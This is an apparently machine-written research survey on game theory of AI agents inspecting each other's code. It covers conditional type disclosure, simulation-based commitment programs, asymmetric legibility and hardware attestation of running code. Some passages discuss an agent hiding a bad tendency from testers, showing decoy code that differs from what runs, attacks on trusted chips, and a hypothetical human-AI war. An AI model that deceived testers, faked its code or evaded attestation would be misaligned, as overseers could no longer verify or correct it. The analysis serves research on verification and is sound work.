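Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of land and air forces because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had learned this, it might have stopped relying on Britain's guarantee against a German attack. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies and journalists could count without inspections.

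The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty over intermediate-range missiles. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. In a second round from 1985 to 1987, the two sides agreed on narrower inspections. One used a sensor at a missile factory to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

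The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but much of that arming might have happened even if inspections had been harmless. Strong evidence shows that negotiators worried about exposure, but it is harder to know which deals they would have signed without that worry.

The missile sensor worked by revealing the relevant fact without exposing the dangerous ones. Where this is impossible, Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying, although both sides would have to trust it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) analyses a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which a mechanism bases its decisions on confidential reports but does not share those reports with the other agents. The decisions may still reveal some of the reports' contents.

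The remaining possibility is for the inspecting side to commit not to exploit what it sees. In Coe and Vaynman's model, deals fail because the monitoring state cannot make that commitment. An AI agent might be able to make it if others can read and verify its policy.

### Programs that control disclosure as well as action

DiGiovanni and Clifton model such commitments without a mediator. Each player learns its own type and then submits a commitment device, which could be a computer program. All players submit their devices at the same time. A device contains two rules:

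- an action rule, which picks the player's action based on the other players' devices, any types they have proved, and a random signal that everyone can see;
- a disclosure rule, which decides, separately for each other player, whether to prove the player's type to them.

The disclosure rule also depends on the other players' devices. Before anyone acts, it reveals either the whole type or nothing, and it can't show a false type.

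Like Tennenholtz's program, both rules respond to which devices the others submitted, not to what those devices end up doing. If they responded to what the devices did, A's device might wait for B's to disclose while B's waited for A's.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for this model. The payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. To define these terms, let t be the list of all players' types, t_j player j's type, and t_−j the other players' types. A plan μ assigns actions, or a lottery over actions, to every possible t. Let u_j be player j's payoff, and x_j(t_j) the payoff player j expects when it knows only its own type t_j.

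Payoffs are feasible if some plan μ produces them, so that for every player and type

x_j(t_j) = E[u_j(t, μ(t)) | t_j].

They are interim individually rational if, for every player j, the others have a punishment τ_−j such that for every type t_j

x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a_j of E[u_j(t, a_j, τ_−j(t_−j)) | t_j].

Here a_j is the action j chooses in response to the punishment. The punishment may depend on the punishers' own types but not on j's, so one punishment has to work against every type of j. j also has to choose its response without knowing the punishers' types.

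In the weak-point example, B can punish A by refusing every deal, which leaves A with 50 on average (60 three times in four and 20 otherwise). A can punish B by refusing every deal and attacking one of the two places at random. The attack reduces B's payoff by 7.5 on average, so a weak B can secure only 12.5 and a strong B 52.5. The odds-based split gives A 60, a weak B 30 and a strong B 70, so it meets the condition easily.

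A payoff is efficient here if no alternative would give every player at least as much and some player more, given their actual types. The theorem covers only efficient payoffs that are also interim individually rational, although DiGiovanni and Clifton describe it as covering all efficient payoffs. For example, a plan that gives A all 100 units is efficient but not interim individually rational, because B would rather fight.

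### Why the theorem holds

The proof constructs a set of devices that work for any plan μ meeting the two conditions. Each device proves its owner's type to every player that has submitted the agreed device. The device plays its part in μ if everyone has submitted the agreed device, and otherwise takes part in the punishment.

1. If all players submit the agreed devices, they all learn each other's types, so they have the information they need to carry out μ.
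2. If one player, j, submits a different device, the others still prove their types to each other but reveal nothing to j. They therefore know enough to carry out τ_−j, and j does not know their types.
3. Because the payoffs are interim individually rational, j then gets no more than x_j(t_j), whatever it does. No type of any player gains by switching.

The converse is also true. Suppose a set of devices gave some player less than the second condition requires. At least one type of that player could do better by switching to a device that played that type's best action, no matter how the other devices responded to the switch. The original devices would therefore not be in equilibrium.

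The second step shows why disclosure has to be conditional. If B had revealed its weak point before A broke the agreement, A could fight and attack that point, getting at least 55 on average, so B could no longer hold A to 50. DiGiovanni and Clifton contrast their devices with earlier ones by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, which reveal their owners' types unconditionally. A player that punishes with such a device also reveals its own type, so fewer agreements are possible.

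### What proof adds to commitment

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, had already covered players that can make conditional commitments but cannot prove their types. In that setting, equilibrium payoffs must also be incentive compatible. For every true type t_j and every type s_j that player j might claim to be,

x_j(t_j) ≥ E[u_j(t, μ(s_j, t_−j)) | t_j].

This extra condition rules out peace in the example. As in Bester and Wärneryd's argument, any plan that never led to a fight or an attack would have to give both types of B the same share. A strong B can secure 52.5 even against the harshest punishment, so A would get at most 47.5, less than the 50 it can secure by fighting. Every equilibrium in Forges's setting is therefore inefficient in this example, even though both sides can read and rely on each other's commitments.

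Verified disclosure removes the condition because a weak B cannot get the offer meant for a strong one. If it submits the agreed device, the device proves that it is weak, and if it submits anything else, A punishes it. A weak B might still gain from lying if it could, but the agreement no longer has to pay it to be honest. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, the need for this payment makes efficient trade impossible.

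### A program that carries out the agreement

The devices in the proof recognise only the agreed devices, so they have the same weakness as Tennenholtz's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a program that tests what its counterpart would do. It extends Oesterheld's simulation method, replacing cooperation with "disclose your type and play your part in μ".

The program has one mode that chooses an action and another that decides whether to disclose. With two players, it usually works like this:

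1. To choose an action, it first simulates the other program's disclosure decision. If the other program would not disclose, it punishes.
2. If the other program would disclose, it simulates that program's choice of action. It plays its part in μ if the other program would do the same, and otherwise punishes.
3. To decide whether to disclose, it simulates both modes of the other program. It discloses if the other program would disclose and play its part in μ.

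With more players, it also discloses to those that disclose to it and are punishing someone else, so that the punishers can coordinate.

These simulations start further simulations, and a shared source of random numbers ends the chain. Each level of simulation has its own number between 0 and 1. If that number is below a small threshold ε, a program deciding whether to disclose does so without checking anything, and a program choosing an action plays its part in μ once the other's type is disclosed, without checking the other's action. The programs can read these numbers but can't determine how deep in the chain they are, so they can't behave well only in simulations.

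Because the numbers are shared, all the simulations at a level can stop together. The whole process ends when two numbers in a row are below ε, which eventually happens with probability 1. Copies of the program then always carry out μ. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that without the shared stopping rule, which two players do not need, the two-player version is very similar to Oesterheld's program.

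The small chance of unconditional cooperation gives a deviating player an opening. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that no player can gain more than

δ = ū((1 − ε)^−2 − 1)

by switching to another program that is sure to finish, where ū is the largest payoff available to any player. For ε = 0.01 and ū = 100, this is 100 × (1/0.9801 − 1), or about 2.03. The deviating player avoids punishment only if at least one of the first two random numbers is below 0.01, which happens 1.99 percent of the time. By an intermediate step in the proof, a player that expects 60 from the agreement could gain at most 1.99 percent of the remaining 40, or about 0.8.

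A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower. At ε = 0.01, it takes about 10,100 levels on average for two numbers in a row to fall below the threshold. Most simulations start two more, so a direct run could involve an astronomical number of simulations, and the programs would have to store and reuse results. At ε = 0.1, the average falls to 110 levels, but the bound on what a deviating player can gain rises to about 23 units.

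The conditions on disclosure are useless if B's code contains its strength, because A reads the code first. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other in a sealed environment that releases only what the devices permit. They leave open how to build such a program from neural networks, though they think learned strategies could replace the parts that choose actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting agents to existing human commitment devices, such as escrow payments and legal contracts, or designing new ones for them. An agent that misused what it learned could lose money held in escrow, but someone would have to detect the misuse.

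### An efficient outcome in which no type loses

The folk theorem does not compare its equilibria with the opaque case. That comparison can be inferred from the theorem with a short argument, but the paper does not state it as a result.

1. Take any equilibrium of the opaque case, with strategies σ and payoffs x_j(t_j). Each type is already making its best reply to the others' strategies without knowing their types. The others' ordinary behaviour, σ_−j, therefore already counts as a punishment that holds every type of j to x_j(t_j). The opaque payoffs are thus interim individually rational.
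2. For each combination of types, check whether the opaque outcome is wasteful. If it is, replace it with an efficient outcome that no player likes less. Leave the other outcomes unchanged, and call the resulting plan μ*.
3. By construction, u_j(t, μ*(t)) ≥ u_j(t, σ(t)) for every player and every combination of types. Averaging over the others' types, each type expects at least x_j(t_j), so the new payoffs are also interim individually rational. They are feasible because μ* produces them.
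4. By the folk theorem, μ* is an equilibrium outcome when disclosure is conditional. It is efficient, and no type of any player is worse off than in the opaque case.

*Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation* (Forges and Salomon, 2014) notes the fact that the first step relies on for games in which each player's payoff depends only on its own type, but the reasoning also holds without that restriction.

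In the weak-point example, A and a weak B already settle at 80 and 20, so μ* does not change their deal. A fight with a strong B gives A 20 and B 60, so μ* replaces it with any split that gives B between 60 and 80. If B gets 70, A's average rises from 65 to 67.5. The weak type could also share in the gain. If a weak B got 21 and a strong B got 65, A's average would be 68 and every type would strictly gain.

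The argument also works when both sides have secrets. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* includes an auction in which two firms bid for a good and both pay their bids, as when companies spend on lobbying for the same contract. Each firm's valuation s is private and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium without disclosure, each firm bids s²/2 and expects to gain s²/2. If the valuations are 0.8 and 0.6, the bids are 0.32 and 0.18. The first firm gains 0.48, and the second loses 0.18.

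With conditional disclosure, the firms can agree that the one with the higher valuation makes a tiny bid and the other bids nothing. The first firm then gains almost 0.8 and the second gains 0. Both do better than before in this case, and every type's expected gain almost doubles, to about s², unless its valuation is tiny. Without proof of valuations, the agreement would fail because the second firm would claim a valuation above 0.8. The winning bid has to be slightly above zero because two bids of zero would tie. A perfectly efficient replacement may therefore not exist in games with a continuous range of actions, but the parties can get as close to one as they like.

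### How much the argument settles

Step 1 assumes that the opaque equilibrium is known, but the parties may disagree about it. In the 100-unit example, suppose A puts the chance of a strong B at 0.65 and B puts it at 0.68. A would have offered 20 in the opaque case by A's estimate, but 60 by B's. The choice hardly matters to A, which expects about 40 or 41 either way, but it raises a weak B's entitlement from 20 to 60. The theorem rules out this dispute by assuming that the players share prior probabilities. Agents that routinely inspect each other would also have few examples of how they bargain without inspection.

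Another difficulty arises when the opaque case is already peaceful, as it is at q = 0.8, where A offers 60 to everyone. Nothing is wasted, so any other outcome would leave someone worse off. To avoid making anyone worse off, A must keep offering 60 even to a B that it can see is weak, although giving that B 60 leaves A with 40 and fighting it would give A 60. A would agree to this before learning B's type, when it expects only 28 from a fight, but it would want to withdraw afterwards, so its commitment must still bind it after the inspection.

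Forges and Salomon show how much this timing matters in a game where two players want different outcomes and each may be flexible or stubborn. When players commit before learning each other's types, one particular agreement holds as long as each player's chance of being flexible is at most 1/2. In an endlessly repeated version, where players can learn the other's type before deciding whether to take part, the same agreement holds only if that chance is at most 1/5.

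The theorem also supports many equilibria in which someone loses. With a 1/4 chance that B is strong, A gets 65 in the opaque case, but efficient equilibria can give it anything from 50 to 77.5. DiGiovanni and Clifton's odds-based split gives it 60. Near the top of the range, a plan could give A 77, a weak B 13 and a strong B 53, so both types of B lose 7. B would accept because A's program would launch a random attack if B refused. In the auction, one firm could take the good every time for a token bid, because its program would bid 1 if the other firm refused.

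Clifton argues that, because an efficient equilibrium is always available, agents that fail to disclose conditionally must be unable to do so. But the parties may also fail to agree on which equilibrium to play, and this dispute could end in conflict. Clifton also warns that more credible commitments could encourage agents to make more threats and increase the total losses from conflict. For example, A would never make the random attack in the opaque case, because A would lose 1.5 on average, but A can use a program to threaten it.

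Outcomes in which no type loses do not require such threats. In step 1, the punishment for refusing to take part is that the others behave as they would in the opaque case. If B submits a different program, A's program can make the offer that A would have made without inspection, without treating the refusal as evidence about B. If both programs responded to every refusal this way, no agreement could leave any type worse off than in the opaque case, because that type could refuse and bargain as before, and the parties would have only the recovered surplus left to divide.

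The agents would not need to agree in advance on what would have happened in the opaque case, since each could read in the other's program how it would bargain after a refusal. But A would then have a reason to program a tougher offer than it would otherwise have made, and its code would not show that the offer had changed.

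## When one side is easier to inspect than the other

Conditional disclosure works best when two agents can read each other equally well. Often, though, one side is easier to inspect or predict than the other, a situation called asymmetric legibility. One company may publish its model while a rival keeps its own secret, or one agent may have far more computing power to study the other. Whether the more readable side loses from this depends largely on whether the other side is reading its policy or its type.

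### A readable policy and a readable type

In the 100-unit example with an 80 percent chance that B is strong, A would get 60 from fighting a weak B and 20 from fighting a strong one. A makes the final offer, and only B is open to inspection. If A reads B's program before making its offer, B can choose a program that fights unless it gets a certain amount. If both types of B use the same program, A can't learn B's strength from it and expects 28 from a fight, so it will give up to 72 to avoid one. If A also knows B's type, a weak B can demand up to 40 and a strong B up to 80.

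| What A can read | Weak B | Strong B | B on average | A on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| B's policy | 72 | 72 | 72 | 28 |
| B's type | 20 | 60 | 52 | 48 |
| Both | 40 | 80 | 72 | 28 |

Nobody fights in any of these cases, so inspection only changes who gets what. A readable policy helps both types of B because it lets B commit to a demand before A moves, which gives B a first-mover advantage. If A can read B's type, a weak B loses its informational rent. If A can read both B's policy and its type, a strong B gains 20 compared with no inspection and a weak B loses 20.

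B is the first mover here even if both sides wrote their programs on the same day, because A learns B's policy before choosing, while B learns nothing about A's. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) makes the same point about agents that care only about consequences. The agent that commits first can largely control the one that learns of the commitment, where "first" depends on what each agent has learned rather than when it committed.

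The advantage also requires B to choose its policy expecting A to read it. If B's program accepts anything above B's reservation value, B gains nothing when A reads it, and if the program is flawed, B may lose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that find a flaw in a counterpart's policy and build a strategy around it, which stronger agents can do more easily.

### Paying to predict the other side

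Reading a program takes effort, so a reader has to decide whether it is worthwhile. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player, the inspector, can simulate the other by giving up a fixed amount of its payoff. The simulation shows exactly what the other player will do, and the inspector then makes its best reply. The other player doesn't know whether it has been simulated.

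In the main example, Alice has savings of $100,000 and can entrust them to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If it defects, Bobble takes both the savings and the profit. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, and the first number in each cell is Alice's.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
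| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without inspection, Alice walks out and both get 0, because Bobble would defect if she trusted it. Now suppose she can pay 7 to simulate the AI. If Bobble always cooperated, she would save the 7 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then do better to defect. If she always checked, Bobble would always cooperate, and checking would be a waste of money. In the cooperative equilibrium, both sides therefore act partly at random:

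- Let d be the chance that the AI defects. Trusting it blindly gives Alice 25(1 − d) − 100d, and checking first gives her 25(1 − d) − 7. These are equal when d = 7/100.
- Let s be the chance that Alice checks. Cooperating gives Bobble 25 whether she checks or not, and defecting gives it 150(1 − s). These are equal when s = 5/6.

Both sides gain from inspection, and the side that can be inspected gains more. Alice averages 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, and Bobble averages 25. In just over 1 percent of cases, the AI defects when Alice has not checked.

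The old outcome is also still possible. If the AI defects at least 72 percent of the time, looking is not worth 7 to Alice, so she walks out and Bobble has no reason to change.

Alice checks 5/6 of the time for any cost of checking between 0 and 20. (Above 20, she does better to walk out.) Her rate of checking has to make Bobble indifferent between a certain 25 and a gamble on 150, and the cost of checking doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. A lower cost instead makes Bobble defect less often. At a cost of 1, Bobble defects only 1 percent of the time, and Alice's average payoff rises to 23.75, while Bobble still gets 25. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Except at a finite number of critical values, a small change in the cost leaves the inspector's strategy the same and changes the inspected player's strategy linearly.

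They also proved that if distrust of the inspected player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few enough resources makes possible an outcome that both sides prefer to every equilibrium without it. Formally, the condition is that both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the inspected player could commit to an action in advance.

### When distrust is not the obstacle

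In other games, inspection can help one side at the other's expense or harm both. In the next two tables, the inspector chooses the row, and the inspector's payoff comes first.

Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 3. If the numbers match, the inspected player pays the inspector 1. If they differ, the inspector pays the inspected player 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
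| 2 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 3 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Without inspection, both players pick at random and the inspector loses 1/3 on average. If inspecting doesn't reduce its payoff, the inspector wins 1 every time. Kovařík and colleagues proved that inspection never helps the inspected player when one side's gain is always the other's loss. B's hidden weak point is similar, because B was safe only while A did not know which of two places to attack.

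Only the inspected player benefits in the following game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without inspection, Left is better for the inspected player whatever the inspector does, so the inspector plays Down. The inspector gets 2 and the inspected player gets 1. But if the inspected player expects the inspector to look, it can play Right, and the inspector's best reply is Up. The inspector then gets 1 and the inspected player gets 2. The inspector is worse off even though looking is free and voluntary. Left and Down remain a possible equilibrium unless someone pays the inspector to look.

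This can happen in bargaining as well. Suppose A knows that B is weak, and each must sign one of two contracts. The first gives 78 units to A and 22 to B, and the second gives 62 to A and 38 to B. If they sign different contracts, they fight, and A gets 60 and B 20. In one equilibrium both sign the first contract, and in another both sign the second. In a third they choose at random and sign different contracts 82 percent of the time, so A averages 61.8 and B 21.8. If A always reads B's program before signing, B's program signs the second contract and A follows. Inspection then removes the conflict, but A gets only 62, which is 0.2 more than in the random equilibrium and 16 less than in the one A prefers. As Kovařík and colleagues note of such games, whether inspection helps the inspector depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached.

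Inspection harms both sides when cooperation depends on a secret. In another of their examples, the inspector proposes a joint project. If the other player accepts, it locks the proceeds behind a four-letter password, which the inspector may try to guess.

| | Inspector | Inspected player |
|---|---|---|
| No project | 0 | 0 |
| Project, no attempt at theft | 100 | 100 |
| Project, right guess | 200 | −10 |
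| Project, wrong guess | −999 | 123 |

There are 456,976 possible passwords, so the inspector does not try to guess the right one, and both players earn 100. If the inspector could read the password for less than 100, it would do so and steal the money. The other player would expect this and refuse the project, so both would earn 0.

Both sides may therefore want inspection to be expensive, though not always as expensive as possible. Kovařík and colleagues extend the example by letting the inspected player choose between the joint project and a guessing game rigged in its own favour. In the rigged game, the inspector loses 150 if it has not looked and wins 150 if it has. Either player can refuse to play. Without inspection, the inspector expects the rigged game and refuses. If inspection is free, the inspected player would lose in both games, so it refuses. If inspection costs 101, the inspector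 has reason to look when it fears the rigged game, but not just to steal an extra 100 in the joint project, so both agree to play. The inspector looks about a quarter of the time and averages almost 100, while the inspected player averages about 75.

### How robust the first mover's advantage is

Small errors in reading could remove the inspected player's advantage. In the game with Left and Right, suppose the inspector misreads the other player's choice one time in a hundred. If the inspector is sure that the other player has chosen Right, it will treat any reading of Left as an error and play Up anyway. The other player can then switch to Left and collect 3, so choosing Right with certainty cannot be part of an equilibrium. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise eliminates the first-mover advantage. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility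 of Commitment*, found that a small cost of looking has the same effect in many standard games, including models of competing firms, because an inspector that is sure what it will see has no reason to pay to look.

These results depend on how the players behave. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which players choose partly at random and the first mover keeps nearly all of its advantage if the noise is small. The game with Left and Right has a similar equilibrium when looking has a small cost. At a cost of 0.2, the inspected player chooses Right nine times in ten, while the inspector looks half the time and otherwise plays Up. The inspector averages 0.9 and the inspected player averages 2. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among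 experienced players. Morgan and Vardy also found that the advantage returns if players are not fully rational. An inspector should probably not count on small errors or costs to protect it.

A more important limitation may be the assumption that the inspector always makes its best reply to what it reads. An inspector that could commit to rejecting unfair demands would be much harder to pressure. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply.

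### Agents that randomise unpredictably

The 2023 model also assumes that the inspector can predict the outcome of any random choice. But an AI agent might use random numbers that nobody else can predict. Someone who inspected its rock-paper-scissors program would then learn only that it plays each move a third of the time. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) found in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that inspection of this kind is useless in a plain trust game.

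In the savings example, suppose Bobble submits an AI that cooperates with probability 0.8. If Alice has simulated it, she expects 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0 from trusting it. She is just willing to trust it, because the 7 she paid for the simulation is already spent. Bobble therefore has no reason to submit an AI that cooperates more often, and Alice never recovers the 7. She stops simulating, the AI defects, and she walks out. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues proved more generally that this kind of inspection cannot produce an equilibrium that is better for both sides if the inspected player sees the other's move before acting.

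Inspection becomes useful again if Alice can choose how far to trust the AI and the AI can't tell which level she has chosen. Their example uses these payoffs, with Alice's first:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice trusts it partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice trusts it fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |

If Alice sees that the AI cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time, she switches to partial trust, which is worse for its owner. The owner therefore sets the rate at 88 percent. Full trust is then worth 5.9 to Alice, more than the 2 she loses by checking. In equilibrium, she checks 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts partially, and 8 percent of the time the owner instead submits an AI that always defects. Alice averages about 3.4 and the owner about 17.2, while both would get 0 without inspection.

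Inspection can also help when the players have to agree on a joint project as well as trust each other. A readable agent does best if it keeps its promises predictable and generates secrets, such as passwords, with unpredictable randomness. An inspector that reads the program for generating a random password still doesn't know the password, so the joint project can go ahead.

### Where unequal legibility comes from

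A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, lets any counterpart rehearse a negotiation against a copy. A rival that only offers access over the internet reveals much less. Publication mainly exposes the policy, since the developer can keep its type (its budget, deadline and reservation value) private. But the counterpart could learn the type by running the copy with different guesses at those values and seeing which guess reproduces the offers it is receiving. The developer might not gain a first mover's advantage in return, because private instructions can change what the published model does.

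Published weights also allow unlimited testing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models a tester that can run an agent several times before deciding whether to deploy it. If the agent cannot tell tests from reality, its chance of hiding a bad tendency shrinks exponentially with the number of tests. An agent that misbehaves one time in ten would have a 12 percent chance of passing 20 tests and a 0.5 percent chance of passing 50.

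A short program with an explicit list of goals is easier to understand than a large neural network, even if both are public. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that advanced AI systems might have elegant designs that are transparent to other agents of similar intelligence. If so, humans and weaker AI systems might still be unable to understand them.

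If one agent has more capacity for analysis, it may understand the other better even when both sides hand over the same files, or none. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a negotiating agent that uses extra computation to run a second language model, which plays the opponent based on the negotiation so far. Better prediction helps an agent find an opponent's flaws and infer its type, but it also makes the agent easier to influence with a commitment. It also doesn't guarantee better terms in practice, since *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) and *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) both include cases in which the better-informed language model did not benefit.

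### AI systems and human institutions

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power, and argues that the winner would be unusually hard to predict. Benchmark scores do not translate into odds of victory. Nobody can fully explain how AI systems arrive at their plans, and the systems may behave differently in situations unlike their tests. The two sides would also fight with unfamiliar methods and at different speeds, and there are no earlier such wars to learn from.

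Uncertainty alone need not prevent a deal, because both sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect the two sides to disagree. Humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently. Humans may be overconfident, since many doubt that AI could ever be a real opponent. Bluffing may also work better when the truth is so hard to measure. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, no deal can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 percent. For example, humans who put their chances at 90 percent could not settle with an AI that put its own at 50 percent.

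Fearon would reply that each side should treat the other's confidence as evidence. But this requires each side to see the other as a competent judge, and Goldstein's overconfident humans don't see the AI that way. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and designing AI systems that analyse information in similar ways to humans. Both measures should bring the two sides' estimates closer together, though with better measurement a weak AI would also lose its informational rent.

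The AI could instead be the more readable side. A developer that controls an AI system can copy it, record its reasoning and test it in thousands of invented situations. The AI cannot copy or test a company or a government in this way, and new leaders may drop their predecessors' promises. The AI's commitments would then be more credible than the humans'. If the AI offered to reveal a hidden ability in return for a later reward, it would be in Alice's position, dependent on a partner it could not check. Inspecting the AI further would not help. The humans would have to make their own promise credible, perhaps through a contract that a court would enforce.

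Both descriptions may fit the same system. A model's developer could learn how it negotiates by running it many times, but still have little idea how strong it would be in a conflict. Its policy would be legible but its type opaque, which is the best combination for a weak B in the 100-unit example.

### Remedies for unequal access

The most obvious remedy is to let each side inspect the other, and it works fairly well for policies. If B can also read A's program, A can install one that rejects any split that gives a weak B more than 30, so B can no longer dictate terms. Many different splits are then possible, as in the earlier case of programs that read each other.

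Reciprocal access works less well for types, because one side's secrets may be worth more than the other's. In the 100-unit example, A has nothing to hide, so a weak B that opened its records in return for access to A's would still fall from 60 to 20 when strong Bs are common. Equal access also does not produce equal understanding if one side has more skill or computing power. Both sides could use the same analysis tools, run by someone they trust, but a more capable agent might still learn more from the results.

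Another remedy is to let both sides disclose only what the side that is harder to inspect can show. This protects informational rents and does little harm if the parties would have settled anyway, but it can do a lot if they would have fought. At q = 1/2, where half of all Bs are strong, a ban on proving strength would waste 10 units on average. The savings example would be worse. Alice has no code to show Bobble, so a rule of equal disclosure would forbid the inspection that earns them 16.25 and 25.

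Compensation lets the parties keep the inspection and share the gains from it, such as the 10 units it saves at q = 1/2. But inspection produces no gains to share in the number-guessing game or the game with Left and Right.

The payment could be a fee for each inspection. In the example with the rigged game, the 101 that the inspector spends on looking is lost. If looking were free but the inspected player charged a fee of 101, neither side's incentives would change, because the fee would be due whatever the inspected player had chosen. The inspector would still have no reason to look just to steal, and the inspected player would average about 25 more. When distrust is the problem, the inspected side may prefer to make inspection cheaper. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues point out that it could simplify its design or subsidise the inspection, but the inspector might then keep some of the subsidy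 and look less carefully.

### When the legible side should refuse

A party should usually accept inspection of its policy if it can choose that policy freely and the other side's distrust is what prevents a deal. Bobble gets 25 if Alice can read its AI and nothing if she can't. Refusal makes more sense in the following cases:

- the inspection would expose a password, a weak point or something similar, and the other side has not committed to leave it alone;
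- the two sides' interests are directly opposed, as in the number-guessing game;
- the inspection would reveal the party's type, and the two sides would reach a deal without it;
- the party's policy has flaws or gives way too easily, and the party cannot fix it first.

A party that can show its program without revealing its type need not refuse all inspection. If strong Bs are common, a weak B gets 72 by showing only its program, 60 by showing nothing and 40 by showing everything.

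Refusing inspection can also make a party look weak, as it does for B under a rule that splits the surplus equally. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing its inspection policy before it knows its agent's strength and making the policy public. If A can verify that the agent would have refused whether it was strong or weak, A learns nothing about the agent's type from the refusal.

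## Checking that the code shown is the code that runs

Suppose B shows A a program that accepts any split giving B at least 30 units, but the program that negotiates for B refuses anything below 60. A offers 30 and ends up in an unexpected fight. Agreements between programs that read each other work only if the program shown cannot differ from the one that runs. Some researchers who hope that AI agents will inspect copies of each other concede that work on such programs rarely discusses how an agent could tell a true copy from a fake.

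Inspection tells A what B will do only if four things are true:

- the copy that A reads is genuine and not a decoy;
- the code in it governs B's behaviour;
- no other copy, later update or human owner can override it;
- A can work out what the code does.

### Why B cannot vouch for its own code

Evidence that the copy matches the code B runs has to come from something B does not control, such as a company that hosts both agents or the chip that B runs on. A digital signature from B would only prove that B sent the copy, because B could also sign a fake. Letting A read the memory of the machine B is speaking from would not be enough either, because that machine might hold a stand-in while the real B runs elsewhere.

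Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. These chips can produce evidence called an attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

1. When a program starts, the hardware computes its hash, a short string that changes if any part of the program changes.
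2. When the program produces an output, the hardware signs a document containing this hash and a hash of the input and output. The chip maker or cloud company vouches for the signing key.
3. The other party checks the signature, computes the hash of the published program for itself, and compares the two.

If everything matches, the published program produced this output from this input. For that one reply, the code is genuine and governs behaviour.

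Jin and colleagues used attestation to prove that a public safety filter had checked the replies of a private chat agent. They altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the reply in another 100, and verification caught every change. The secure environment made the filter and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second.

The hardware measures only the filter, not the private agent that the developer loads afterwards. A negotiator could be built the same way, with a short public program that enforces rules such as "never attack a weak point learned through inspection" and a private model that chooses offers within those rules. Then A would need to understand only the public program. But that program must have no security flaws, because a private agent that could run its own commands might use them to get around the rules. Jin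 and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to written prompts.

If B keeps the whole program secret, A learns little from an attestation, because a hash identifies a program but reveals nothing about its properties (Imamura, *Attestable Audit*, 2026). A proof about the secret code is not enough on its own either, because proving that code is safe does not show that the agent is running it (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

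In Imamura's solution, one secure environment compiles the secret source code and certifies the hash of the resulting program. Another runs tests on the source code and certifies the results. A then checks that both certificates refer to the same source code and that B is running the compiled program. Because a developer could run many tests and show only the favourable results, A should specify in advance which tests it requires.

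Attestation still requires trust in the chip's maker and in the chip's resistance to attack. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites attacks that exploit timing and patterns of memory access, and Imamura acknowledges that low-cost physical attacks exist. These attacks are especially worrying in bargaining, because B may own the machine and have the strongest motive to break into it. Running the program on a machine owned by someone neither side controls would be safer.

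### Updates and other copies

Schlegel and Sun note that code can change after an inspection. A can guard against this by demanding a fresh attestation with every message, but B's future behavior is harder to verify. Even if A verifies that B's current program would not attack next year, B's owner may have replaced the program by then.

An attestation also cannot show that B has no other copies elsewhere. This may not matter to A if any other copies have no control over the disputed assets. Suppose the disputed money is in an account that pays out only on the attested program's signature, and only that program holds the key. Another copy of B could not spend the money. Armies and employees are much harder to tie to one program, since their owner can give them new orders. Code inspection should therefore be most reliable in disputes over assets that software fully controls.

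### Proofs that need no trusted chip

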